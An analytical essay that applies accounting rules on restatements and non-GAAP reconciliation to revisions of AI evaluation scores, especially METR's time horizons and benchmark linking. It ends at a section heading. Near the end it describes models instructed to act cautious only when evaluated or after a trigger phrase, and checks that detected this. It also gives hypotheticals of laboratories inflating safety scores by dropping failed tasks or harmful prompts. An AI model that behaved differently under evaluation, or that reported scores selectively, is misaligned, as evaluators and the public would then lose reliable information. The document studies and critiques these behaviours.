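If an error is material to accounts that investors already have, the company must warn them not to rely on those accounts and issue corrected ones. Accountants call this a "Big R" restatement. A "little r" restatement deals with an error that was too small to matter in any past year, but would distort the current year's accounts if the company left it alone or corrected it all at once. The company corrects the old figures when it next publishes them for comparison, without withdrawing the earlier accounts.

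Little r restatements often involve small errors that accumulate. Suppose a company overstates its profit by $2 million a year for five years. In the fifth year, the error in that year's income is $2 million, which may be immaterial, but the error on the balance sheet has reached $10 million. Companies used to be able to choose which amount to use when judging whether an error was material. In 2006 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, told them in Staff Accounting Bulletin 108 to consider both.

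An evaluator should measure each new version of a safety test against both the previous version and the oldest version still used for comparisons, because small shifts can add up. Claude Opus 4.8's rate of harmful answers rose by half a point between May and July, and five shifts of that size in the same direction would more than double the original rate.

When a company listed on a US exchange restates its results, a rule the SEC adopted in 2022 also requires it to recover bonuses that executives would not have earned on the corrected figures. The rule covers the three years before the restatement, includes little r restatements, and applies even if the executive did nothing wrong.

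Investors react strongly when companies restate their accounts, and much more strongly when the misreporting was deliberate. Palmrose, Richardson and Scholz (2004), in *Determinants of Market Reactions to Restatement Announcements*, studied 403 restatements from 1995 to 1999 and found that the share price fell by about 9% on average over two days, after adjusting for market movements. Hennes, Leone and Miller (2008), in *The Importance of Distinguishing Errors from Irregularities in Restatement Research*, separated honest mistakes from deliberate misreporting and found average falls of about 2% for mistakes and 14% for misreporting.

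The penalties may also affect what companies admit. Paul Munter, then the SEC's acting chief accountant, noted in 2022 that little r restatements had grown from about 35% of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020. Companies may be making fewer serious errors, or they may be classing serious errors as minor ones. *Why Do Restatements Decrease in a Clawback Environment?* (Pyzoha, 2015) gives some reason to suspect the latter. In its experiment, financial executives who stood to lose more incentive pay were less willing to accept an auditor's proposed restatement, although the effect was smaller when the auditor was high-quality.

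Readers of safety scores may not behave like investors, but an evaluator who promptly admits an honest mistake probably has less to fear than one caught hiding one. A rule that punished every correction equally would give laboratories a reason to present corrections of errors as improvements in method.

### METR's time horizon and the January 2026 revision

The evaluation organisation METR has revised its widely quoted 50% time horizon several times and published a good deal about how it did so. The measure is the length of software task that a model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing, with length defined as the time a human expert needs. It doesn't measure how long a model can work unattended.

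METR sets the length of each task by timing skilled professionals, who are paid to attempt it, and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. METR then runs a model on every task several times and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

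In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and updating 53 others. It also switched from its own harness, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. Estimates for older models mostly fell, and those for newer ones rose.

| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
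| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Rankings stayed the same after the revision, but the gaps between models changed. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old estimates and 1.5 times on the new ones. Comparing Opus 4.5's new estimate with GPT-5's old one would give a ratio of 2.3.

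The trend changed too. For models since 2023, the doubling time of the longest horizon fell from 165 days to 131. This 21% drop means 2.8 doublings a year instead of 2.2, which is 26% faster progress, though METR described it as 20% faster. Over a year, horizons would grow 6.9-fold instead of 4.6-fold. Part of the difference may come from the models included, which aren't exactly the same in the two trends.

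The large percentage drops for GPT-4 probably reflect small changes in performance. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI systems than tasks that take 30 minutes. In that range, a slight change in a model's success rate greatly changes its estimated time horizon. The same data imply that going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

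METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the old series. It said it left out the others because some were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to the harness, and some had been too far behind the best models at release to affect the trend. Only the first reason clearly meets FASB's test for impracticability. Adapting the harness for GPT-2 or GPT-3 was presumably possible with more work, and leaving out weaker models is a judgement about materiality.

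That judgement is sound for the trend but not for every comparison between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did not get a new estimate in January. On the old tasks its horizon was 122 minutes, close to GPT-5's 138. GPT-5's new estimate is 214 minutes, and comparing that with Sonnet 4.5's old estimate makes Sonnet 4.5 look far weaker.

METR's longer trend, which starts in 2019, had a doubling time of 196 days under both methods, but the newer version still uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. If those estimates would also have fallen on the new suite, as they did for both versions of GPT-4, the long-run doubling time would be shorter than 196 days.

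### Separating the harness from the tasks

The tasks and the harness changed together, so it's impossible to tell from the published before-and-after figures which change moved a score. To find out, METR ran three models on all four combinations of old and new tasks and harnesses. The horizons below are in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, old harness | Old tasks, new harness | New tasks, old harness | New tasks, new harness |
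|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, changing the harness lowered the horizon by 17% on the old tasks but raised it by 3% on the new ones. Changing the tasks raised the horizon by 23% in the old harness and by 53% in the new one. Together, the two changes raised it by 27%, and there is no single correct way to divide that rise between them. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes could be made attributes a fall of about 8% to the harness and a rise of about 37% to the tasks.

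METR concluded that the harness accounted for a relatively small share of the changes. The results on the new tasks support this, since none of the three models' horizons moved by more than a few minutes. The changes were larger on the old tasks. With the new harness, Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164 while o3's fell from 94 to 78, so Sonnet's went from 1.3 times o3's to 2.1 times. Chance may explain much of this. When METR compared success rates task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 differed significantly between harnesses, and both did better in the old one.

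Testing four combinations takes more runs than rerunning the old models on the new setup, but a few models are enough to estimate each effect. Without the extra runs, a reader could have attributed o3's higher figure to better software around the model.

### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the fitted chance of success is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The software had penalized large values of *β*, which made every curve slightly too shallow.

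Strong models gained most from the penalty. They succeed on most of the tasks in the suite, so their 50% point lies near or beyond the longest tasks and depends on how the curve is extrapolated. For example, a curve that passes through 80% at two hours reaches 50% at 8 hours if *β* is 1, but at 11.3 hours if *β* is 0.8. METR reported that removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier language models less. The penalty had tended to make the weakest models look worse, so it also exaggerated progress somewhat.

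The correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was about 12 hours after the correction, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The error still matters because, unlike random noise, it shifted the estimates for all the strongest models in the same direction, and more data would not have removed it.

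Reasonable choices of method can change the figures more than this mistake did. METR found that other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Using only private tasks, which models are less likely to have seen in training, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%.

One of METR's checks shows that the standard curve can lower a model's estimated horizon even when its results improve. If every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes is counted as a success, Opus 4.6's estimated horizon drops from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, and without them it is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

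Nguyen and Fithian recalculated the time horizons of 26 AI systems from METR's existing runs. Instead of assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, they used a flexible curve shared by all the systems. Their estimates predicted results on held-out tasks better than the baseline did. A company that changes its accounting method usually has to argue that the new one is preferable, whereas an evaluator can often test whether a new statistical method predicts better.

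### The November 2026 update

By May 2026 METR was warning that its task suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November it published an update with a new set of tasks, TH2, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones.

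Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. Opus 4.6's score of 12 hours came from the older suite, so the two figures show a more than threefold improvement only if Opus 4.6 would also score about 12 hours on the new tasks.

Doubling times are just as easy to mismatch. Faisal gives the latest one as 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is shorter than January's figure of 131 days for models since 2023, but longer than its figure of 89 days for models since 2024. Newsroom America attributes a doubling time of four months to the original plot, but the trend METR first published in March 2025 was about seven months, measured from 2019. Compared with four months, the latest figure looks like a slight acceleration, but compared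 with seven, it looks as if progress has almost doubled in speed. Readers need to know which years, models and version of the suite each number is based on.

Some of the open-ended tasks have no automatic score. In one, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers judge them. The researchers found none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Scores like these can drift as the judges' expectations change. If METR keeps the old designs, the same people can regrade them, mixed in with new ones, without knowing which model wrote which.

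### Classifying METR's revisions

METR's changes don't divide neatly into the accounting categories, and January's update contained all three.

| Revision | Closest accounting category |
|---|---|
| 73 tasks added (January) | Change of method |
| Vivaria replaced by Inspect (January) | Change of method |
| Human times revised for 26 tasks (January) | Change of estimate |
| Faulty scoring repaired or removed (January) | Correction of an error |
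| Penalty removed from the curve fitting (March) | Correction of an error |
| Much longer tasks added to the time horizon (November) | Change of method, partly a better estimate |
| Designing evaluations (November) | A new measure, with no past figures to revise |

METR presented the January changes as improvements to the suite, and many were. It also said it had generally changed or removed tasks because their descriptions were confusing, models could easily pass them without doing the work, or the scoring had errors. If a scoring program marks a wrong answer as right, that is an error by FASB's definition. The effect of correcting such errors on each model's score belongs in a separate column from the effect of adding 73 sound tasks, because only the errors mean that the old scores were wrong under the method used at the time.

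It can also be hard to tell an error from a choice of method. Statisticians often deliberately use penalties like the one in METR's curve fitting. If METR had chosen this one for good reasons and described it, removing it would have been a change of method. Under FASB's rules, moving from an accounting method that isn't generally accepted to one that is counts as correcting an error, which settles many such cases. AI evaluation has no agreed list of acceptable methods, so the best available substitute is the evaluator's own published description. If the calculation didn't follow that description, the result was an error.

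By that test, the treatment of failed human attempts is a matter of method. METR sets task lengths from successful attempts only, and says so. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that including failures would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because a person giving up after many hours is evidence that a task is long. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. This is reassuring about one source of uncertainty, but January's revision shows that changing the tasks can shift the trend by more.

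FASB's accounting rule for estimates fits AI scores badly. If METR timed more people on a task and found that it takes six hours instead of four, the rule would apply the new length only to future models. A model tested after the change would then get a longer time horizon than an equally good model tested earlier.

FASB's reasons for leaving past estimates unchanged don't apply to model evaluations. A company's past profit depended on forecasts that were reasonable when it made them. But a fixed version of a model has the same abilities now as when METR first tested it, and better evidence about the tasks improves the estimate of those abilities. Evaluators should therefore apply revised estimates to old models too, as METR did in January. The original figure is still useful for judging whether a past release decision was reasonable, because it shows what information was available to the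 decision-makers at the time.

### A procedure for an evaluator

Most of the accounting rules work for AI scores once the rule on estimates is changed. An evaluator who adopts a new test or calculation, or discovers a mistake, could proceed as follows.

1. Check that the model is the same. If the developer has updated it, the new score describes a different model and should not replace the old one.
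2. Save the old scores with the version of the test, the analysis code and the result of every run. METR's public dashboard keeps its original series beside the current one, and its data files cover both.
3. Give the reason for each change: a new method, new information or a mistake. If several changes come at once, estimate their effects separately, if necessary by running a few models in every combination.
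4. Recalculate every older model that will appear beside a new one. A change to the analysis or to the human times needs only the saved results. A change to the tasks or harness needs new runs.
5. Mark each score that could not be updated and give the reason for that particular model. Keep these scores out of rankings and trends that use the new method, or show them as a visibly separate series.
6. Publish the old and new scores together, with the effect on any ranking, trend or safety threshold. For an error, state plainly that the old scores were wrong.
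7. Correct the old figure wherever else it appears, and look again at decisions that relied on it.

METR did much of this in January, when it published old and new estimates side by side and explained why models were missing, though by group instead of model by model. The March entry in the change log on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mentions only a regularisation mistake "that affected our measurements" and gives no amount. Readers had to go to a separate analysis for the effect on each model. Publishers also need to search their pages for old figures. After the May 2026 update, the FAQ on the same page still gave GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes, the estimate from before January.

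FASB's position on cost is probably too strict for an independent evaluator. METR's tests take about 1,000 runs per model and usually at least one or two weeks. If METR had to rerun every old model before changing anything, it might keep a flawed suite for longer. Critics of retrospective application feared that it would discourage changes in this way. Cost is an acceptable reason not to rerun a minor model, provided the evaluator says so and doesn't plot the old score as if it were a new one.

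METR has a good reason to leave out a model that is "no longer available", but the laboratory that made it may still have the weights. Unless the laboratory has deleted them or can no longer run them, it can still put the model through a new safety test, so withdrawing the model from customers is not a good reason to leave it out.

When an outside evaluator loses access to a model, the runs it saved may still be useful. Of METR's 170 original tasks, 102 went into the January suite unchanged. Another 13 changed only in their estimated human time, so old attempts at them are still valid once the new estimate is applied. An evaluator could compare a withdrawn model with a current one on these 115 tasks without running the old model again. The comparison would have fewer long tasks and wider confidence intervals than one on the full suite. The harness would also differ, although the four-way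 test gives some idea of how much that matters.

It is better to run new tests on a model before its developer withdraws it. METR ran an early GPT-4 version and OpenAI's o1-preview on the new tasks while it still had access, using the old harness because the new one wasn't in use yet. Developers could make this routine by announcing withdrawal dates well ahead and giving evaluators access for a final round of tests.

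A revised score can also call an earlier decision into question. If a corrected result puts a model above a danger threshold, the laboratory can't undo the months it offered the model with lighter safeguards. FASB has a rule for a comparable case in accounting. In its example, a new inventory method raises a past year's profit, and the company decides to pay its employees an extra $6 under a profit-sharing agreement. The company records the payment in the year it changes its method, because that is when the consequence occurred. A laboratory should likewise correct the old score in the old model's record, strengthen the safeguards now, and report the date it did so.

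## Linking old and new tests when old models cannot be rerun

If a laboratory has deleted an old model, nobody can run it on a new test. An evaluator may still be able to estimate its score using a method from exam boards, which set a different paper each year.

When this year's students get lower marks than last year's, either the students are weaker or the exam is harder. To find out which, an exam board can repeat some of last year's questions. If both groups do equally well on the repeated questions, the rest of the new exam is harder, and the board adjusts the marks. Testing specialists call this equating, and they call the repeated questions anchors. People who take both exams can also serve as anchors. This is rarely practical in schools, but *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that it works well for language models, which can be run on every test.

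### The item response formula

Item response theory, the statistics behind much modern equating, relates each result to the test-taker's ability and the task's difficulty. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of success is

1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A model's log-odds of success on a task, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal its ability minus the task's difficulty. If all the tasks in a test are equally difficult, and those in a new test are harder by a fixed amount, every model's log-odds are lower on the new test by that amount.

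Suppose two anchor models have taken both tests. The table gives their scores, with log-odds in brackets.

| Model | Old test | New test | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor A | 40% (−0.41) | 20% (−1.39) | −0.98 |
| Anchor B | 60% (0.41) | 36% (−0.58) | −0.98 |

The new test is therefore harder by 0.98 log-odds. A new model that scores 50% on it has log-odds of 0, so its log-odds on the old test should be 0.98, a score of about 73%. A deleted model that scored 50% on the old test should score about 27% on the new one.

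Adding a fixed number of percentage points would not work because it can produce impossible scores. The anchors scored an average of 22 points lower on the new test than on the old one, so a model that scores 80% on the new test would get 102% on the old one. Converting the score using log-odds instead gives 91%.

If each test has 500 independent tasks, the 95% interval around the estimate of 73% runs from 67% to 78%. Running the new model on the old test would give an only slightly narrower interval, from 69% to 77%. The larger risk is that the new model doesn't follow the same pattern as the anchors.

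If no model took both tests, evaluators can link the tests through tasks that appear in both. Suppose a deleted model solved half of the shared tasks, and current models that solve half of them also solve 20% of the new tasks. The deleted model would probably have solved about 20% of the new tasks. Evaluators need the deleted model's result on every task to make this estimate, because its total score isn't enough to work out how it did on the shared ones.

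Saved answers can help when only the grader has changed. In a study of AI essay marking, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that upgrading a grader within the same model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. It recommends having graders mark a fixed set of essays regularly and adjusting for any shift before combining scores. A set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts in the study. A laboratory that has kept all of a deleted model's answers can have the new grader mark them again instead of estimating the shift.

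### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used models as anchors to link 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. Their formula treats a whole benchmark like a single task and adds a slope:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^−(slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope depends on how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes a later version of the system, compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model's capability score has to rise by about 35 points for the model to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but by only about 13 points on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope.

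A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test, provided a chain of shared models connects the tests they did take. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because such models connect the tests only weakly. The scores determine only relative positions, so the researchers set the difficulty of one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 of 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 a year.

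This rate was fairly stable across 100 refits that each left out some benchmarks at random, with 95% of the estimates falling between 0.43 and 0.64. They also tested whether developers had tuned their models to the benchmarks they advertise. Models came out 0.12 higher on those benchmarks than on others, equal to about two and a half months of progress, but chance could explain the difference.

The method can't correct for mismatched testing conditions. Many scores came from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models, and the fit attributes any resulting difference to capability or noise. The weights are also partly arbitrary, since splitting one benchmark into two would double its influence. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are because few models have done well on them yet.

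Epoch AI used the method to build the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI refits the whole index as results arrive, so a model's score may shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again. Scores being compared should therefore come from the same date. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Anthropic's internal version adds the company's own benchmarks and has appeared in its system cards since Claude Mythos Preview.

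Evaluators can also apply the method to a dangerous capability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared on newer, harder tests but not on several of the older ones, where both models scored close to the maximum.

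### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR's time horizon places tasks on a common scale according to how long they take people. In principle, a new set of tasks could be added to that scale even if it has no tasks in common with the old set and no model has been tested on both. This works only if tasks that take people the same time are about equally difficult for AI, whichever set they come from.

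Nguyen and Fithian used METR's 228 tasks to test how the time humans need for a task relates to its difficulty for AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty from the AI systems' results, allowing for similarities between related tasks. Each doubling of human time added a nearly constant amount of difficulty, as METR's standard method assumes, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty changed little.

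The study compared its flexible curve with a variant of METR's method, taken from *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026), that gives every AI system's curve the same slope. The flexible curve did better on all 12 measures of prediction. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. The methods nearly agree on the strongest systems, so the finding changes estimates of past progress more than the latest scores.

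The study also estimated each system's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

For longer tasks, difficulty could level off again or rise more steeply with human time, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that checks on a straight-line model would miss such a change. Anyone joining METR's November results to the older series should first plot estimated difficulty against human time for the new, much longer tasks.

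### Where the assumptions fail

A link between two tests assumes that both measure the same ability, which is only roughly true even for capabilities. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Anthropic's models do better at programming, and worse at mathematics, than their general scores predict, although the gap in mathematics may be narrowing. Anchors should come from several developers, because a link from a mathematics test to a programming test that used only Claude models as anchors would overestimate how well other developers' models can program.

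Tasks also need to keep the same relative difficulty. A task that is unusually easy for one group of test-takers, compared with others of equal ability, makes a bad anchor. Evaluators can look for such tasks and drop them. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) did this for safety prompts in different languages. In one set of simulations, half the prompts changed in relative difficulty between languages, but at most about 4% of the 40 prompts chosen as anchors were unstable. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) adds a useful precaution in a related setting by choosing stable items without any results from the developer whose model it is scoring.

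Leaked answers may distort a link more than a ranking. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reports that leaks rarely change the order of models, but a link depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose the two anchors in the earlier example scored 40% and 60% on the old test because they had memorised some answers, and would otherwise have scored 30% and 50%. The new test would then be harder than the old one by only about 0.56, and a new model that had seen no leaked answers would score about 64% on the old test, not 73%.

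In practice, there are often too few anchors, or models scored on both the old and new tests. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined seven models that METR had measured on both its original tasks and the January 2026 version. If one model's old horizon was ten times another's, its new horizon was about 16 times as long, so a single multiplier would not accurately convert old horizons to new ones. But the estimate of 16 was imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 10.5 to 25. Costa estimated that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a constant multiplier would take about 31 shared models with a similar spread of scores. Fewer would be needed if the anchors covered the whole range of ability.

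The choice of scale also affects the result. Costa compared six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, the models' scores shifted by nearly the same amount from the old test to the new one, with a slope of 0.98. In percentage points, the slope was 1.31, so the models seemed further apart on the new test. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted benchmark scores about as well as their S-shaped curve.

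Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that because of this kind of choice, an index can show which model is better but not how much better. Test designers aim new benchmarks at what current models can almost do, and Lewis warns that a change in how they choose what to test could look like a change in AI progress. The formula separates the two only by assuming that the curves for all benchmarks differ only in position and slope. This objection is strongest against claims that progress has sped up or slowed down. It matters less for estimating how a deleted model would have scored on a similar test, because anchors on either side of that model limit how much the choice of curve can change the estimate.

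Forecasts depend more on the choice of statistical model than estimates of the past do. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four item response models to METR's results. The models fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed widely.

### Linking scores for safety behaviour

One number can summarise capabilities fairly well because they tend to improve together, but safety behaviours are less closely related. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected results from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single underlying trait explained only 47% of the variation between models and fitted the data badly. Three traits explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context.

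Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01, so a test of refusals can't replace a test of honesty. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89 and are better candidates for linking. But models that did well on them tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model can therefore move up the linked scale just by refusing more requests, including harmless ones.

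Test names are a poor guide to which tests can be linked. Do-Not-Answer rewards refusing harmful requests, but its results correlated with those of TruthfulQA, which measures truthfulness.

Even a strong correlation among past models may not hold for the next one, because a developer can target a single behaviour in training. Suppose an old test makes harmful requests directly and a new one hides them in role-play. One anchor gives harmful answers to 4% of the old requests and 10% of the new ones, and the other does so for 6% and 14.5%. The laboratory then trains its next model on role-play requests, and the model gives harmful answers to 5% of the new requests. Using the link, the laboratory would estimate a rate of about 1.9% on the old test. If the training did not change how the model handles direct requests, the real rate could still be 4%.

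Adding more anchors from before the training change would not fix this, because none of them had the special training. The evaluator would have to run the new model on at least some of the old prompts, which is usually possible because the new model is available even when the old one isn't.

Low failure rates also make it hard to compare the difficulty of two tests. If an anchor fails on 5 of 500 prompts in each test, the tests look equally hard, but the true odds of failure could differ by a factor of about 3.5 in either direction. An anchor with no failures has no finite log-odds. Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after adjustment. Anthropic's harmless response rates of 98% or more would not count towards that minimum.

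Item response models can at least help find AI models whose results don't fit the usual pattern. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs, this instruction applied only to one category of harm or only after a trigger phrase. A check for unlikely combinations of passes and failures detected at least 80% of these selective cases, with a false alarm rate of 10%. An evaluator could run the same check on a new model before linking its scores. The check would be less useful for a model that behaved more cautiously on every prompt, because its combination of results could still look normal. Detecting that requires an earlier estimate of the same model's ability.

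Linking therefore suits capabilities, including dangerous ones such as hacking, better than it suits refusal, honesty or resistance to misuse. For those behaviours, a link between two versions of the same test is defensible if both use the same scoring rule, the anchors fail often enough to measure, and the developer hasn't changed how it trains the behaviour. Few published safety scores meet all of these conditions.

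### When to leave a gap

An evaluator can test a link before using it by leaving out each anchor in turn and predicting its old score from the others. If the predictions miss by five points, the link can't support a claim that a new model is three points better. The test is weak with only two anchors, and it is least informative about a new model much stronger than either.

Leaving a gap in the series is more accurate than linking old and new scores when the metric's definition has changed, when the tests have no suitable anchors, or when most scores are close to 0% or 100%. For example, OpenAI ran one setup of its hacking challenges on o3 and earlier models and a "refactored" one on GPT-5 and later models, so no model has scores on both to serve as an anchor. Epoch AI enters them in its cyber index as two separate sets of results and uses other benchmarks to place the models on a common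 scale.

On a chart, the old line should stop where the old test stops. Any linked estimates need a different marker, an uncertainty interval, and a note naming the anchors and the assumed curve. When the laboratory has deliberately retrained a safety behaviour, it is usually better to start a new series and include every older model that still runs.

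## Reconciling a laboratory's own figure with a standard one

A laboratory can have good reasons to measure safety in its own way, just as a company can for publishing "adjusted earnings" beside the profit calculated under standard accounting rules. Readers can use both figures if the publisher shows how to get from one to the other. The SEC, the US markets regulator, has required listed companies to show this since 2003, after a period in which some companies' own figures made weak results look strong.

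### From "pro forma" earnings to Regulation G

Suppose a company loses $10 million under GAAP after spending $25 million on closing a factory and $15 million on share awards for its staff. It considers neither cost part of its normal business, so it adds both back and announces adjusted earnings of $30 million. Around 2000, companies usually called such figures "pro forma" earnings.

The SEC had already objected to the practice in 1973. It conceded that GAAP income might not always reflect a company's performance, but rejected letting each company choose its own best measure and present it to shareholders "as Truth". The SEC's *Conditions for Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2002) quotes this passage to explain why the agency was proposing new rules.

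In December 2001 the SEC published a formal warning about pro forma figures in the Federal Register. The SEC accepted that these figures could help investors see how a company's core business was doing. But it noted that the term had no defined meaning and that companies produced the figures by "selective editing" of their GAAP results, so investors could be deceived if a company turned a loss into a profit without a clear explanation. The SEC said a figure would not generally count as misleading just because it departed from GAAP, provided the company explained each departure in plain English and gave the amount.

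A month later the SEC brought its first case over pro forma earnings, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. In a 1999 press release, Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts had left a one-time charge of $81.4 million out of its quarterly earnings but included a one-time gain of $17.2 million without disclosing it. The SEC ordered the company not to do it again but imposed no fine.

Congress made reconciliation compulsory in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, which followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Senate committee behind the provision wanted investors to see a company's own figure and the GAAP figure together. The SEC implemented the requirement through two sets of rules, which took effect in March 2003. Regulation G covers almost any public statement that contains a non-GAAP measure. Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook on what companies must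 disclose alongside their accounts, adds stricter requirements for documents filed with the SEC.

### What companies must do

The table summarises the main duties in the SEC's *Conditions for Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2003). Earnings releases have a separate column because some of the stricter duties apply to them too.

| Duty | Any public statement | Earnings releases | Filings |
|---|---|---|---|
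| Do not mislead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Show the most directly comparable GAAP figure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reconcile the two figures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give the GAAP figure equal or greater prominence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explain why the company's own figure is useful | No | Yes | Yes |
| Obey specific bans, for example on names that resemble GAAP terms | No | No | Yes |

A reconciliation of past results must give amounts, so the company with adjusted earnings of $30 million would have to publish its $10 million loss and the two costs it added back. For forecasts, the company can leave out amounts that it can't obtain without unreasonable effort, but it must identify what is missing and how much that is likely to matter.

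Item 10(e) also bars a company from removing a cost from its earnings as "non-recurring" if a similar cost arose in the past two years or is reasonably likely to arise in the next two. The same rule would be useful in AI testing. Before leaving a batch of failures out of its score because they came from an "isolated" fault, a laboratory could check whether it used that explanation for its last few models.

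The rules have changed very little since 2003, according to KPMG's *Non-GAAP financial measures* (2026). The SEC's staff have provided most of the later guidance by publishing answers to common questions. *SEC Continues To Focus on Non-GAAP Measures* (2023), a summary by the law firm Cravath, dates the main updates to 2010, 2016 and December 2022.

The 2010 update relaxed earlier guidance, for example by allowing a company to publish a measure that its own managers don't use. In 2016 the staff became stricter and warned companies against removing one-off charges while keeping one-off gains, as Trump Hotels had done. Evaluators can make the same mistake when they repair a test. If a laboratory looks for faulty tasks only among those its model failed, it will remove undeserved failures but keep undeserved passes, and the model's score will rise even if faults were equally common among the tasks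 it passed.

In the 2022 update, the staff went further and began treating an operating cost as recurring even if it arises only occasionally and at irregular intervals. They also hold that some measures are so misleading that no disclosure can correct them. A safety score could mislead in the same way. If a laboratory removed every prompt that had ever produced a harmful answer and then reported a harmful-answer rate of 0%, a full description of the method would not make that figure informative.

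The SEC staff's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021) gives examples of undue prominence that are specific enough for laboratories to borrow. A company breaks the rule against undue prominence if it puts its own measure in a headline without the GAAP figure, charts only its own measure, or calls its own result "record performance" without describing the GAAP result just as prominently. The reconciliation must also start from the GAAP figure. By these standards, a laboratory could not announce its "safest model yet" based on its own metric and put the standard result in an appendix. It also could not publish a table listing only the better of a model's two ARC-AGI-3 scores.

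### When the measure itself changes

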